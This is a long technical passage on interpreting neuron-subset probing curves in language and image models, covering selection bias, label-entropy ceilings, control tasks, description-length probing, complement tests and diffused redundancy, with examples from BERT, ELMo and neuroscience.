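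### Searching from the top down

Durrani and colleagues search upward and stop at the first size whose measured loss is within tolerance. A set whose true loss equals the tolerance has about an even chance of passing, and each further size is another opportunity to pass by luck. An equivalence test at each size reduces the risk to 5% per size, but if five sizes were just outside the tolerance and their tests were independent, at least one would still pass 23% of the time.

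Searching in the other direction, from nearly all the neurons down, solves this problem. The researcher can then use fixed sequence testing, which *Learn then Test* (2021) describes for tuning predictive algorithms. This method tests the hypotheses in an order chosen beforehand and stops at the first failure. It can make a false claim only if the largest size in the sequence that is truly outside the tolerance passes its test. That happens at most 5% of the time, so the tests need no further correction. *Confident magnitude-based neural network pruning* (2024) uses the same stopping rule to choose how much of a network to remove.

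The search stops at the smallest size that the data show to be sufficient, but a smaller set may also be sufficient. The data show that a set is too small only if the lower end of the interval for its loss is above the tolerance. Plotting an interval at every size therefore usually gives three regions: sizes that are too small, sizes for which the data are inconclusive, and sizes that are large enough. These conclusions hold only for the ranking in use.

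### What averaging over random subsets hides

Neuroscientists were the first to run into further problems with random-subset curves. Several studies of brain–machine interfaces, which turn brain activity into movements of a cursor or a robotic limb, had found that performance levelled off at around 50 recorded neurons. One paper concluded that larger recordings could not improve performance. Lebedev (2014) used simulations in *How to read neuron-dropping curves?* to show the flaw in this argument.

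Each simulated neuron's firing rate was the sum of the signal, its own noise, and noise it shared with the others. Lebedev fitted a linear regression to recover the signal from ten simulated minutes of activity, then scored it by the correlation between its output and the true signal over the next ten minutes. He first drew random subsets of every size from a pool of 50 neurons. As the subsets approached 50 neurons, their scores converged and the curve appeared to saturate. When he drew subsets of the same sizes from a pool of 5,000, the curve didn't saturate and the scores stayed more spread out. With up to 500 neurons per subset, performance kept improving well past 50.

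The scores converged in the small pool because the subsets were nearly identical. Two different subsets of 49 neurons out of 50 have 48 in common. Two random subsets of k neurons from a pool of N share, on average, a fraction k/N of their members. For 40 neurons, this average overlap is 80% in a pool of 50 and 0.8% in a pool of 5,000.

Overlap reduces the scatter in the scores without biasing their average. Over many random pools of 50, the mean score at each size would be the same as for subsets drawn directly from the 5,000, because a random part of a random sample is also a random sample. But a small scatter is easily mistaken for a sign that more neurons wouldn't help, so *Selective control of prefrontal neural timescales by parietal cortex* limits its subsets to 120 neurons.

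The neurons in a BERT layer are the whole population rather than a sample, so the end of the curve is the true value for that layer. However, the narrow scatter near the end is not evidence that the neurons are interchangeable. If researchers discard some neurons before computing the curve, as Gurnee and colleagues did, the curve cannot show what those neurons would have added.

Ranked curves also depend on the pool. In Lebedev's simulations, the best 30 to 50 neurons did practically as well as the entire pool, whether it contained 50, 500 or 5,000 neurons, so the curves levelled off at similar sizes. But the plateau was higher for larger pools, because their best neurons always outperformed the best from smaller ones.

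Averaging can also make concentrated information look spread out. Lebedev simulated a pool of one informative neuron and 49 that produced only noise, and the average curve still rose gradually. A random subset of k neurons contains the informative one with probability k/50. If a probe is 100% accurate with that neuron and 50% accurate without it, average accuracy is 50 + k percent. The average is 75% at 25 neurons and doesn't reach 99% until 49, although the informative neuron alone is enough for perfect accuracy.

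With five informative neurons, any one of which is enough for perfect accuracy, the curve levels off like a typical plateau. Average accuracy is about 84% at 10 neurons and 99% at 25, and it comes within half a percentage point of 100% at 29.

Error bars may not reveal this. In the pool with one informative neuron, half the 25-neuron subsets score 100% and half score 50%. None score the mean of 75%, yet the standard error of that mean over 500 draws is only about 1 point. Plotting every draw would show the two groups. Lebedev recommends adding a ranked curve and a plot of how well each neuron does alone.

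### Too many neurons for the training data

A curve can also flatten because the probe has too little training data to benefit from more neurons. In *Performance of Feature Selection Methods*, Dougherty, Hua and Sima (2009) split the expected error of a classifier with k features and n training examples into three parts:

expected error = ε + C(k) + D(k, n)

Here ε is the lowest error that any classifier could achieve with all the features, C(k) is the extra error from having only k of them, and D(k, n) is the extra error from estimating the classifier from n examples. As k grows, C falls and D generally rises. If D starts to rise faster than C falls, accuracy peaks and then declines. If the two changes cancel out, the curve is flat even though the added features are informative.

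The cancellation occurs in a made-up layer of 100 neurons with independent noise of the same size. The first neuron's average activation differs between the two classes by 2 standard deviations, and that of each of the other 99 by only 0.1. The probe assigns a new item to the class whose average activations in the training data are nearer. With 324 training examples, its accuracy is about 84% on both the first neuron alone and all 100, and nearly the same in between. With ten times as many examples, accuracy is still 84% on the first neuron but rises to 86.5% on all 100.

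Dougherty and colleagues found that the number of features at which accuracy peaks depends heavily on the data. In one simulation with 30 weakly correlated features, a linear classifier benefited from all of them once it had more than about 90 examples. With strongly correlated features, accuracy peaked at 8 features, even with 200 examples.

Overfitting also makes the full-layer probe less accurate, so a small set can match it more easily. The CCG probe on all of BERT's neurons, which had 12.7 million weights and was trained on 39,101 sentences, was slightly less accurate on the test set than the probe on 1,500 neurons. Researchers should therefore compare small sets with the most accurate size on the curve as well as with the full layer.

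A researcher can test the plateau by plotting one learning curve for the selected neurons and another for the full layer. *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models* (2012) defines a learning curve as performance as a function of the number of training examples. If the gap between the two curves is still widening at the largest training set, the plateau reflects a shortage of data.

Zhu and colleagues derive a theoretical guarantee that about 40,000 examples will bring a probe on 4,096 neurons within 5 percentage points of the best possible accuracy. But they count the possible probes as 2³² times the number of weights, when the correct number is 2³² raised to the power of the number of weights. With the correct count, their formula requires about 73 million examples.

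### Choosing and testing on the same data

Suppose all 768 neurons in a layer are pure noise, and a researcher picks the one that best predicts two equally common labels on 100 test items. Each neuron scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, so the best of 768 will typically score around 66%. This selection bias inflates the scores of small subsets most. It doesn't affect the full layer's score, because using every neuron involves no selection, so the plateau seems to begin at fewer neurons than it should.

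Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured a similar effect on simulated gene data with 40 samples, 6,000 features and meaningless labels. They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data and trains on the rest, and estimated the error as the cross-validated error of the best setting. This estimate was below 30% for 18.5% of the datasets with one classifier and for 38% with the other, though the true error was 50%.

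Probing studies are open to the same bias. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) examines networks trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Choosing the best layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, the apparent advantage of an intermediate layer over the output became a disadvantage.

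The remedy is to rank the neurons, set the penalties and choose how many neurons to keep without using the test data. *Truth Neurons* (2025) does this by separating selection from statistical analysis. When there is too little data for a separate test set, researchers can use nested cross-validation, which repeats the entire selection inside each training portion and scores the result on the held-out portion. In Varma and Simon's simulations, this removed nearly all the bias.

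Repeating the selection on different splits also shows how stable the set is. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) looked for neurons that distinguish human from AI-written text among the 9,216 coordinates of BERT's 12 layer outputs at the first position of each text. For text by GPT-4, a sparse probe selected 74 neurons on average over 15 splits. Sixty neurons appeared in at least 12 of the 15 selected sets, and 106 appeared in at least one.

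The number of neurons selected depended strongly on the number of texts and the penalty. At the chosen penalty, the probe selected 9 neurons on average from 1,000 texts and 80 from 7,500. With 7,500 texts, the average ranged from 18 to 283 across the penalties tried. Agreement between the selected sets also improved with more texts, but some of this improvement comes from Lebedev's overlap problem. The pool was too small for more than one draw of 10,000, so any two draws of 7,500 shared most of their texts. Selecting neurons separately from two halves of the texts would be a stricter test.

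## Checking whether the task is too easy for the probe

A probe that already gives the right label nearly every time has little room to improve, so its accuracy curve flattens even if the remaining neurons are informative. In a hypothetical layer of 768 neurons with independent noise, each neuron's average activation differs between two classes by one standard deviation. An ideal linear probe is 69% accurate with one neuron and 99.5% accurate with 27. If the plateau begins where accuracy comes within half a percentage point of its maximum, it begins at 27 neurons. Any other 27 would do equally well, because each of the 741 neurons left out is as informative as each one included.

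### The ceiling set by the labels

The entropy of the labels limits what any set of neurons can contribute:

H = −Σ_v p(v) log₂ p(v)

where p(v) is the share of items with label v. Two equally common labels have an entropy of 1 bit, 20 have 4.32 bits, and two labels that split 90 to 10 have only 0.47 bits. The mutual information between labels and activations can never exceed H.

Neuroscientists worked out how quickly a growing set of neurons approaches this limit. Gawne and Richmond (1993), in *How independent are the messages carried by adjacent inferior temporal cortical neurons?*, recorded from 28 pairs of neighbouring neurons in a part of the brain that responds to objects and faces. Their model assumes that every neuron carries I₁ bits about the stimulus and that any two neurons share a fraction y of that amount. The first neuron contributes I₁, the second (1 − y)I₁, the third (1 −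 y)²I₁, and so on. The sum for N neurons is

I(N) = (I₁/y) [1 − (1 − y)^N]

which levels off at I₁/y. They measured I₁ = 0.23 bits and y = 0.2, so the curve should level off at 1.15 bits. But their stimuli had an entropy of 5 bits, and they concluded that the overlap between neighbours can't hold for all pairs.

The overlap has a natural value if it is random. Samengo, in *Independent neurons representing a finite set of stimuli*, treats the H bits as an area and lets each neuron cover a random part of it of size I₁. Once N neurons cover I(N) bits, a new neuron lands on uncovered area with probability 1 − I(N)/H, so on average

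I(N+1) = I(N) + I₁ [1 − I(N)/H]

Each neuron therefore shrinks the shortfall H − I(N) by the factor 1 − I₁/H. This gives the formula above with y = I₁/H, and the curve now levels off at H. With I₁ = 0.2 bits, the size of the plateau depends heavily on the number of labels:

| Equally common labels | H (bits) | Overlap y | Neurons needed for 95% of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.200 | 14 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.100 | 29 |
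| 20 | 4.32 | 0.046 | 64 |

The last column is close to 3H/I₁. The table holds I₁ fixed, but merging labels in a real experiment can lower I₁ along with H, so a researcher has to measure both. The formula also describes an average over random choices of neurons, and a ranked curve will usually rise faster.

Recordings from a macaque fit the formula well. In *The representational capacity of the distributed encoding of information*, Rolls, Treves and Tovee analysed the responses of 14 neurons, which responded mainly to faces, to 20 pictures of faces. One neuron carried 0.33 bits on average and all 14 carried 2.77 bits, while the share of faces identified correctly rose from 14% with one neuron to 67% with all 14. With 0.33 bits and 20 stimuli, the formula gives 2.90 bits for 14 neurons, so the ceiling alone predicts nearly all of the observed slowdown. The curve from the same neurons clearly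 saturated at 2 bits when only 4 of the stimuli were used, but was still rising towards a higher limit with 9 or 20. The researchers recorded one neuron at a time, so the data can't show the effects of noise that neurons share.

### Telling a ceiling from real duplication

Samengo suggests comparing the measured overlap with I₁/H. If I₂ is the average information in a pair of neurons, the overlap is

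y = (2I₁ − I₂) / I₁

A ceiling would produce an overlap close to I₁/H even without any special redundancy. Gawne and Richmond's neighbouring neurons had an overlap of 0.2, over four times the 0.046 expected from the stimuli, so those neurons did duplicate each other to some extent.

The comparison is useless when a single neuron already carries all the information about the label. Neurons 1 and 2 in the four-neuron layer each carry the full bit about the tense, so y and I₁/H are both 1. Both values would be the same even if the two neurons differed in every other respect. A more detailed label solves this. With the four sentence types as labels, H is 2 bits. Neurons 1 and 2 carry 1 bit each but only 1 bit together, so y is 1 while I₁/H is 0.5. Neurons 1 and 4 carry 2 bits together, so their overlap is 0.

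### A ceiling set by the inputs

A dataset with little variety also restricts the activations themselves. In many brain recordings, a few independent directions of variation account for most of the activity of hundreds of neurons. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, trace this to the simplicity of the experiments. They define neuronal task complexity, which is roughly the number of distinct activity patterns that a task could evoke if activity changes smoothly with the task's parameters, such as the direction of an arm movement and the time since it began. They prove that the dimensionality of the recorded activity can't exceed this number. In recordings from monkeys reaching in eight directions, they found that the task's simplicity was the likely source of the low dimensionality. Recording more neurons during the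 same task would therefore not have made the data richer.

A second theorem explains why a small sample of neurons can be enough to recover the geometry of the activity patterns. If the patterns are randomly oriented relative to the individual neurons, the number of neurons needed grows only with the logarithm of the task complexity.

The four-neuron layer is an extreme case of the first result. Its dataset has four kinds of sentence, and four points span at most three dimensions, even in a layer of 4,000 neurons. Probing datasets built from a few sentence templates have the same weakness, as do selection methods that ignore labels, such as Mele and colleagues' mapping entropy.

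### Ten neurons for one task, 290 for another

In language models, plateau size varies widely between tasks. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) applied minimal neuron selection to BERT and XLNet, two language models with 9,984 neurons each, and required the selected neurons to keep at least 97% of the accuracy achieved with all of them.

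| Task | Labels | Training items | Neurons, BERT | Neurons, XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two questions mean the same? | 2 | 363,846 pairs | 10 | 20 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 2 | 104,743 pairs | 40 | 20 |
| Is a sentence positive or negative? | 2 | 67,349 sentences | 30 | 70 |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? | 2 | 3,668 pairs | 190 | 170 |
| Does one text imply another? | 2 | 2,490 pairs | 320 | 400 |
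| Part of speech | 44 | 150,000 words | 290 | 280 |
| Semantic tags | 73 | 150,000 words | 330 | 290 |
| CCG supertagging | 1,272 | 150,000 words | 330 | 690 |
| Chunking | 22 | 150,000 words | 750 | 660 |

The counts of ten neurons for question similarity and 290 for parts of speech don't show how many neurons BERT uses to represent each. Question similarity has only two labels, so its ceiling is at most 1 bit. The activations also came from different models. Dalvi and colleagues used the original BERT for the word-level tasks. For the sentence-level tasks, they first fine-tuned the model, meaning they continued its training on the task in question, and then probed the activations at the first position of the input. Fine-tuning pushes the answer into the position that the probe reads, which raises I₁ in the formula while H stays small. Dalvi and colleagues give a similar explanation: the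 network learns to condense a sentence into a few high-level features, whereas word-level tasks need capacity for every word.

The number of labels can't be the whole explanation. Judging whether one text implies another is also a two-label task, yet it took 320 neurons in BERT, about as many as CCG supertagging, which has 1,272 labels. Chunking has half as many labels as part-of-speech tagging but needed more than twice as many neurons.

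The amount of fine-tuning data fits the sentence-level results better. The three tasks with more than 67,000 training items needed 10 to 40 neurons in BERT, and the two with fewer than 4,000 needed 190 and 320. XLNet shows the same divide. This supports the fine-tuning explanation, although a small training set also makes both the ranking and the probe less reliable. The count for textual implication is especially unreliable because the test set has only 277 items, so 3% of the full accuracy is about six items. A cleaner experiment would merge the 44 parts of speech into two groups and keep the model and sentences the same.

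### Control tasks and selectivity

A task can also be too easy because the probe learns it by heart. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with labels that have nothing to do with language. For part-of-speech tagging, the procedure is:

1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw a random tag, using the same tag frequencies as in the real data.
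2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever its context.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these labels and use its accuracy to compute the selectivity.

A probe can succeed on the control task only by identifying each word and memorising its arbitrary tag, so it has no basis for tagging words absent from its training data.

Two probes with nearly the same real accuracy can differ widely in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang used ELMo, an early language model whose layers have 1,024 neurons each. On its first layer above the word embeddings, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered real accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches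 off units during training and was the most popular way of restraining probes, didn't help on this task.

Durrani and colleagues measured selectivity for their minimal sets. For parts of speech in BERT, it was 14.45 with all the neurons and 31.68 with the selected 400, which they take as a sign that their selection works. But real accuracy barely changed, so nearly all of the increase comes from the control task, where accuracy fell from about 81.6% to 64.2%. A linear probe for 44 tags has about 439,000 weights with 9,984 neurons as input and 17,600 with 400, so any 400 neurons would leave it less capacity to memorise. Crediting the ranking with the improvement would require comparing the selectivity of the selected neurons with that of random sets of 400.

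High selectivity is good evidence that a probe doesn't depend on memorising words one at a time. It is unrelated to the ceiling set by the labels, and it doesn't show that the network learned anything relevant. Hewitt and Liang also tested a version of ELMo with untrained layers above the word embeddings, and a linear probe on it still had a selectivity of 20.6. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, therefore goes too far when it says that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property.

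Low selectivity can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting a language model instead of training a separate classifier. It reached 74.48% on random tags and was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels have no counterpart in the activations. Each tag, though random, is a fixed function of the word, and activations contain information about words. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives each word the same tag in every sentence, even a word such as "love" that can be a noun or a verb, so a pure memoriser is the best possible model for the task.

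Both objections are reasons to tailor the control to the shortcut most likely in a given dataset. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether transplanting an activation vector from a model's step-by-step reasoning will produce the right answer. Vectors from early steps succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position alone. One control gives every vector from the same position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels within each position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any link between the labels and individual vectors. The paper measures performance by AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random success above a random failure. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B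 and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Untrained networks and words without context

Baselines show how much of a probe's accuracy is available without the representation under study. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, a linear probe for part-of-speech tagging was 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first trained layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on the network with untrained upper layers. The second layer's accuracy was only 0.3 points above the untrained network's, but its selectivity (tagging accuracy minus control task accuracy) was 31.4, compared with 20.6. This suggests that probes on the trained layer depend much less on identifying the word.

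The simplest word-identity baseline ignores the network altogether and gives each word its most common tag. A close substitute is a probe on the embedding layer, which represents a word before the network takes its context into account. Dalvi and colleagues' results for BERT include such a probe:

| Accuracy (%) | Embedding layer | All layers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 89.6 | 95.2 | 5.6 |
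| Semantic tags | 81.5 | 92.0 | 10.5 |
| Chunking | 77.5 | 94.6 | 17.1 |
| CCG | 70.0 | 90.1 | 20.1 |

Only the differences in the last column could reflect what the network computes from context. Chunking and CCG have the largest differences, and they also had the largest minimal sets in Durrani and colleagues' experiment. Part-of-speech tagging may need few neurons largely because the word itself nearly determines the tag.

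Comparing the trained network's whole subset curve with an untrained network's helps show whether a plateau reflects training. If both curves flatten at the same subset size and accuracy, the plateau reflects the task and the words in it, and gives no evidence about what training put into the selected neurons. A clear gap between the curves rules out that explanation, but the trained network's curve may still have flattened only because accuracy reached 100%.

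### Log loss and description length

Accuracy depends only on which label the probe ranks first. Log loss also depends on how confident the probe is. It is the average of −log₂ p over the test items, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. On a two-label task, a probe that gives every correct label a probability of 0.6 and one that gives it 0.99 are both 100% accurate, but their log losses are 0.74 and 0.01 bits. Subtracting the loss from H gives a lower bound on the information in the activations, here 0.26 and 0.99 bits. A log-loss curve can therefore keep improving well after accuracy levels off. However, a few confident mistakes can dominate the average, because an item whose correct label was given a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 10 bits.

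Description length adds the effort of learning the task. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. In their online code, she sends the first t₁ labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on those labels, use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With K possible labels and S blocks, the total is

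L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} log₂ p_i(block i+1)

where p_i is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels of the next one. Suppose there are 1,000 two-way labels, and each costs 1 bit until the probe has learned the task and 0.1 bits afterwards. If the probe needs 100 examples, the total is 190 bits. If it needs 500, the total is 550 bits, even though the final accuracy is the same.

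Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a probe that has two hidden layers. Layer 0 is the embedding layer.

| ELMo layer | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Real code (kilobits) | Control code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took 1.7 times as many bits to encode. Description length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. In a related experiment on layer 1, the probe was 97.8% accurate on the trained network and 95.7% accurate on the untrained one, with code lengths of 192 and 294 kilobits. Code length also ranked layers 1 and 2 in the same order across random seeds, while their ranking by accuracy changed.

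A second version of the method, the variational code, includes the probe's weights directly in the code length and removes units that don't shorten the total. For real part-of-speech tags, it cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to between 33 and 75. But it still kept 406, 664 and 750 of the 1,024 input neurons on the three layers probed, so a very simple probe can still draw on most of a layer.

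Ivanova and colleagues recommend description length for measuring how easily a feature can be extracted, rather than whether it can be extracted at all. On a subset curve, it can reveal a false plateau. If the code keeps getting shorter after accuracy levels off, the additional neurons are making the labels easier to learn. If the code stops getting shorter, the result is harder to interpret, because each new neuron adds weights to learn, which can lengthen the code even if the neuron is informative. No code can save more than H bits per label, so using description length doesn't remove the limit set by having only two labels.

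### Making the task harder

The direct way to test for a ceiling is to make the task harder. If the probe had to use the 768 neurons from the beginning of this section to separate two finer categories whose averages differ by a quarter of a standard deviation, the plateau would begin at about 420 neurons instead of 27. Splitting "verb" into its tenses or replacing a yes-or-no label with a graded one has a similar effect.

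Adding classes has a similar effect, and both random and ranked subsets then need more neurons. It's best to keep the inputs fixed and compare coarse and fine versions of the same labels, because the network may represent two different tasks differently. If the subset size at which random-subset curves flatten follows 3H/I₁ as the labels get finer, the ceiling is enough to explain the plateau. If the curve still flattens at the same small size on a task with much higher entropy, and accuracy is well below 100%, the ceiling is no longer a plausible explanation. Even then, those neurons might not be enough for other distinctions that nobody labelled.

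Reducing the training data also makes a task harder, but it is a poor way to find a minimal set. Hewitt and Liang cut the training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and 400. For part-of-speech tagging, this increased selectivity, because the real task takes fewer examples to learn than arbitrary tags do. For predicting which word another word depends on, it greatly reduced accuracy on the real task. Too little data can also produce a plateau by itself.

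Testing a probe on data from another source shows whether it has learned a pattern that holds only in its own dataset. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to estimate writers' language proficiency from their texts. On familiar data, the middle layers of larger models gave the best results. On texts from other collections, accuracy dropped and the best model changed irregularly from layer to layer, apparently because the probes had learned to detect the texts' language and topic.

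*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared probes that detect harmful requests with a classifier that saw only the words. The probes clearly beat the classifier on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. A small set of neurons that reaches the plateau on the first kind of test might therefore do little more than detect alarming vocabulary. Repeating the entire subset curve on the independent prompts would show whether larger sets generalize better.

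### High accuracy without a dedicated feature

A probe can pass a demanding test even when no neuron is devoted to the property. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, used sparse probes to detect 1,500 two-word phrases from MLP neurons, with an average AUC of 0.988. They then checked whether the text that most strongly activated each selected neuron contained the target phrase, and it almost never did. Features from transcoders, which are separately trained sparse substitutes for MLP layers, passed the same check for 75.6% of the phrases. The selected neurons must have responded mainly to other things while still reacting differently enough to the phrase for a probe to detect it. This check takes little effort and is worth running before calling a minimal set "the neurons for" something.

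Related properties cause the same problem. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for that digit can succeed by reading the 21. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, examined such quantities in three language models doing two-digit arithmetic. They studied activations in the residual stream, the running sum that each layer of a transformer adds to. In 89% of 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and quantity, the average activations varied with the quantity more than chance would explain. The researchers also fitted geometric shapes, such as a helix, to the activations, and refitted them after removing the directions associated with related quantities. In 81% of the 1,330 cases where they could make this comparison, they classified the shape as inherited from a related quantity. Only 46 cases passed all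 four tests, which covered decodability, shape, ownership (whether the shape was the quantity's own or inherited) and effect on the model's output.

These verdicts depend on which related quantities the researchers listed, and a product's last digit counts as inherited because the product fully determines it. Inherited shapes affected the output about as often as the others did. So the model may well use the directions that a probe finds, but the probe's label can misdescribe what they represent.

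## Checking whether the remaining neurons carry the same information

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that fewer than 1% of the neurons in a language model's hidden states are enough to predict the model's expected reward. The paper attributes the hidden states' ability to predict reward to this small subset, which would be right if the other 99% carried no information about reward. But the curve would flatten at the same point if those neurons repeated the subset's information many times over, because once a probe has the selected neurons, repeats improve it no more than neurons unrelated to reward do.

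### Two ways to add nothing

As before, Y is the label, S the selected neurons and R the remaining ones. With tense as the label, pairs of neurons from the four-neuron layer show how the conditional information I(Y; R | S) can differ from the unconditional information I(Y; R).

| S | R | Information R adds once S is known | Information in R alone | R is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | Neuron 4 | 0 bits | 0 bits | Irrelevant |
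| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | 0 bits | 1 bit | Redundant |
| Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | 0.5 bits | 0 bits | Useful only with S |

In the first two rows, the ranked curve is at 100% with one neuron and stays there with two. We can't tell from this curve whether the second neuron is irrelevant or redundant, because a ranked curve never includes a probe on R alone.

Such a probe measures exactly what is missing. Bi, Zhu and Calhoun (2025), in *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization*, mention partial information decomposition, which splits information about a label into unique, redundant and synergistic parts:

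I(Y; R) = unique to R + redundant

I(Y; R | S) = unique to R + synergistic

The redundant part is available from either S or R, and the synergistic part only from both together. No part can be negative, so if the second line is zero, as on a perfect plateau, R has no unique information and there is no synergy. All the information R carries about the label is then redundant.

The measure Bi and colleagues themselves propose uses no labels. It quantifies how far the neurons' joint distribution is from the one they would have if they were independent. A second copy of neuron 4 would therefore raise the measure as much as a second copy of neuron 1, although only neuron 1 carries the tense.

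### The complement test, step by step

1. Find a small set S₁ whose accuracy is within tolerance of the full layer's, without using the test data.
2. Delete S₁ from the activations and train a new probe of the same type on the rest, tuning its penalties again.
3. Compare its test accuracy with chance (always guessing the commonest label) and with the full layer, using intervals.
4. If the rest is within tolerance, rank the remaining neurons afresh, find a small sufficient set S₂ among them, and delete that too.
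5. Continue until a probe on the remaining neurons is no longer within tolerance. The number of sets deleted, k, is the number of disjoint sufficient sets found.

The new ranking in step 4 matters because the old one depended on S₁. For instance, greedy selection ranks a duplicate of an early choice near the bottom, since the duplicate adds nothing once the original has been selected. After the deletion, the duplicate may be the best neuron left.

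If accuracy falls to chance in the first round, this kind of probe cannot extract any of the information from the remaining neurons alone. If accuracy stays within tolerance, S₁ is not the only set of neurons that carries the information. If accuracy falls in between, such as 80% when the full layer gives 95% and chance is 50%, the remaining neurons carry some of the same information but not enough to replace S₁.

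In the four-neuron layer, the test deletes neuron 1, then neuron 2, then neurons 3 and 4 together, so k is 3. If k is at least 2, no neuron is necessary, because no neuron belongs to all the sets. If extra neurons never lower performance, the smallest disabling set has at least k neurons, because it must include at least one from each set, and at most the total number deleted. In this layer the bounds are three and four, and the smallest disabling set has three neurons, as before.

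### When the count is wrong

The test can miss sufficient sets because each deletion can remove neurons that other sufficient sets need. Let t be +1 for past tense and −1 for present, and q be +1 for questions and −1 for statements. Suppose that a layer's four neurons carry t + q, t − q, q and another copy of q. Each of the two mixed neurons is 75% accurate alone, and their sum gives the tense exactly, so a ranking by individual accuracy selects that pair. Deleting it leaves only the two copies of q, and accuracy falls to 50%, so the test finds one sufficient set. But each mixed neuron also gives the tense when paired with a copy of q, so the layer contains two disjoint sufficient sets. The count k is therefore a lower bound, and it is worth repeating the test with different rankings and with random splits of the layer.

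The type of probe also matters. If the remaining neurons include two whose product equals t, a linear probe on those two will do no better than guessing, while a small neural network can learn the tense perfectly. A more powerful probe is also better at memorising, so it needs its own control task in every round.

A shortage of data is often the most serious problem, because the remaining neurons usually far outnumber the selected ones. Cavus and colleagues applied five diagnostics to their hallucination neurons, but none involved deleting the selected neurons and training a new probe on the rest, which would test uniqueness more directly than the correlations they relied on. However, without the nine neurons they selected on trivia questions, the new probe would have 348,151 inputs and at most 2,000 questions to learn from, so poor accuracy might reflect overfitting rather than missing information.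 The full-layer probe has almost the same number of inputs, which makes it a fairer comparison than the sparse probe. A learning curve for the probe on the remaining neurons would show whether more data would close the gap in accuracy.

A high count of disjoint sufficient sets also doesn't prove that any neurons are copies. The hypothetical layer of 768 neurons with independent noise contains 28 such sets of 27 neurons for the easy label, largely because of the accuracy ceiling, but only one for the label that needs about 420 neurons.

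### Random subsets of image networks

A quicker check is to train probes on random subsets of neurons. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) did this with 30 image-recognition networks in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*. Their best-known result is for ResNet50, pre-trained on ImageNet photographs. A linear probe on a random 20% of the 2,048 neurons in its penultimate layer came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

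They define the diffused redundancy of a layer with N neurons as

DR = 1 − f*/N

where f* is the smallest f that satisfies

(1/|M_f|) Σ_{m ∈ M_f} T(m)/T(all) ≥ δ

M_f is the set of all subsets of f neurons, T(m) is the accuracy of a new probe on subset m, and δ is the share of full accuracy that the experimenter wants to keep. There are too many subsets to average over, so Nanda and colleagues drew five subsets at each of a few sizes.

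With δ = 0.9, ResNet50 has a redundancy of 0.90 for CIFAR-10 but only 0.20 for Flowers, a set of flower species. Converting their results to numbers of neurons makes the networks easier to compare:

| Network | Neurons in layer | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Pets (37) | CIFAR-100 (100) | Flowers (102) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 115 | 77 | 192 | 192 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 102 | 51 | 256 | 256 |
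| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 205 | 205 | 1,024 | 1,638 |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 102 | 102 | 410 | 1,024 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 205 | 205 | 819 | 819 |

For CIFAR-10, the number of neurons needed only doubles across these networks, while the width of the layer varies more than tenfold. Much of the difference in redundancy on this task therefore comes from the layer width N in the denominator. Nanda and colleagues also narrowed the penultimate layer of ResNet50, and the redundancy gradually disappeared. When the layer had eight neurons, the probe needed about 90% of them.

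The two tasks with about 100 classes need more neurons, and Nanda and colleagues suggest that the number of classes may be the reason. It can't be the only reason, since Pets has 37 classes and never needs more neurons than CIFAR-10. ImageNet contains many dog breeds, which may help with Pets.

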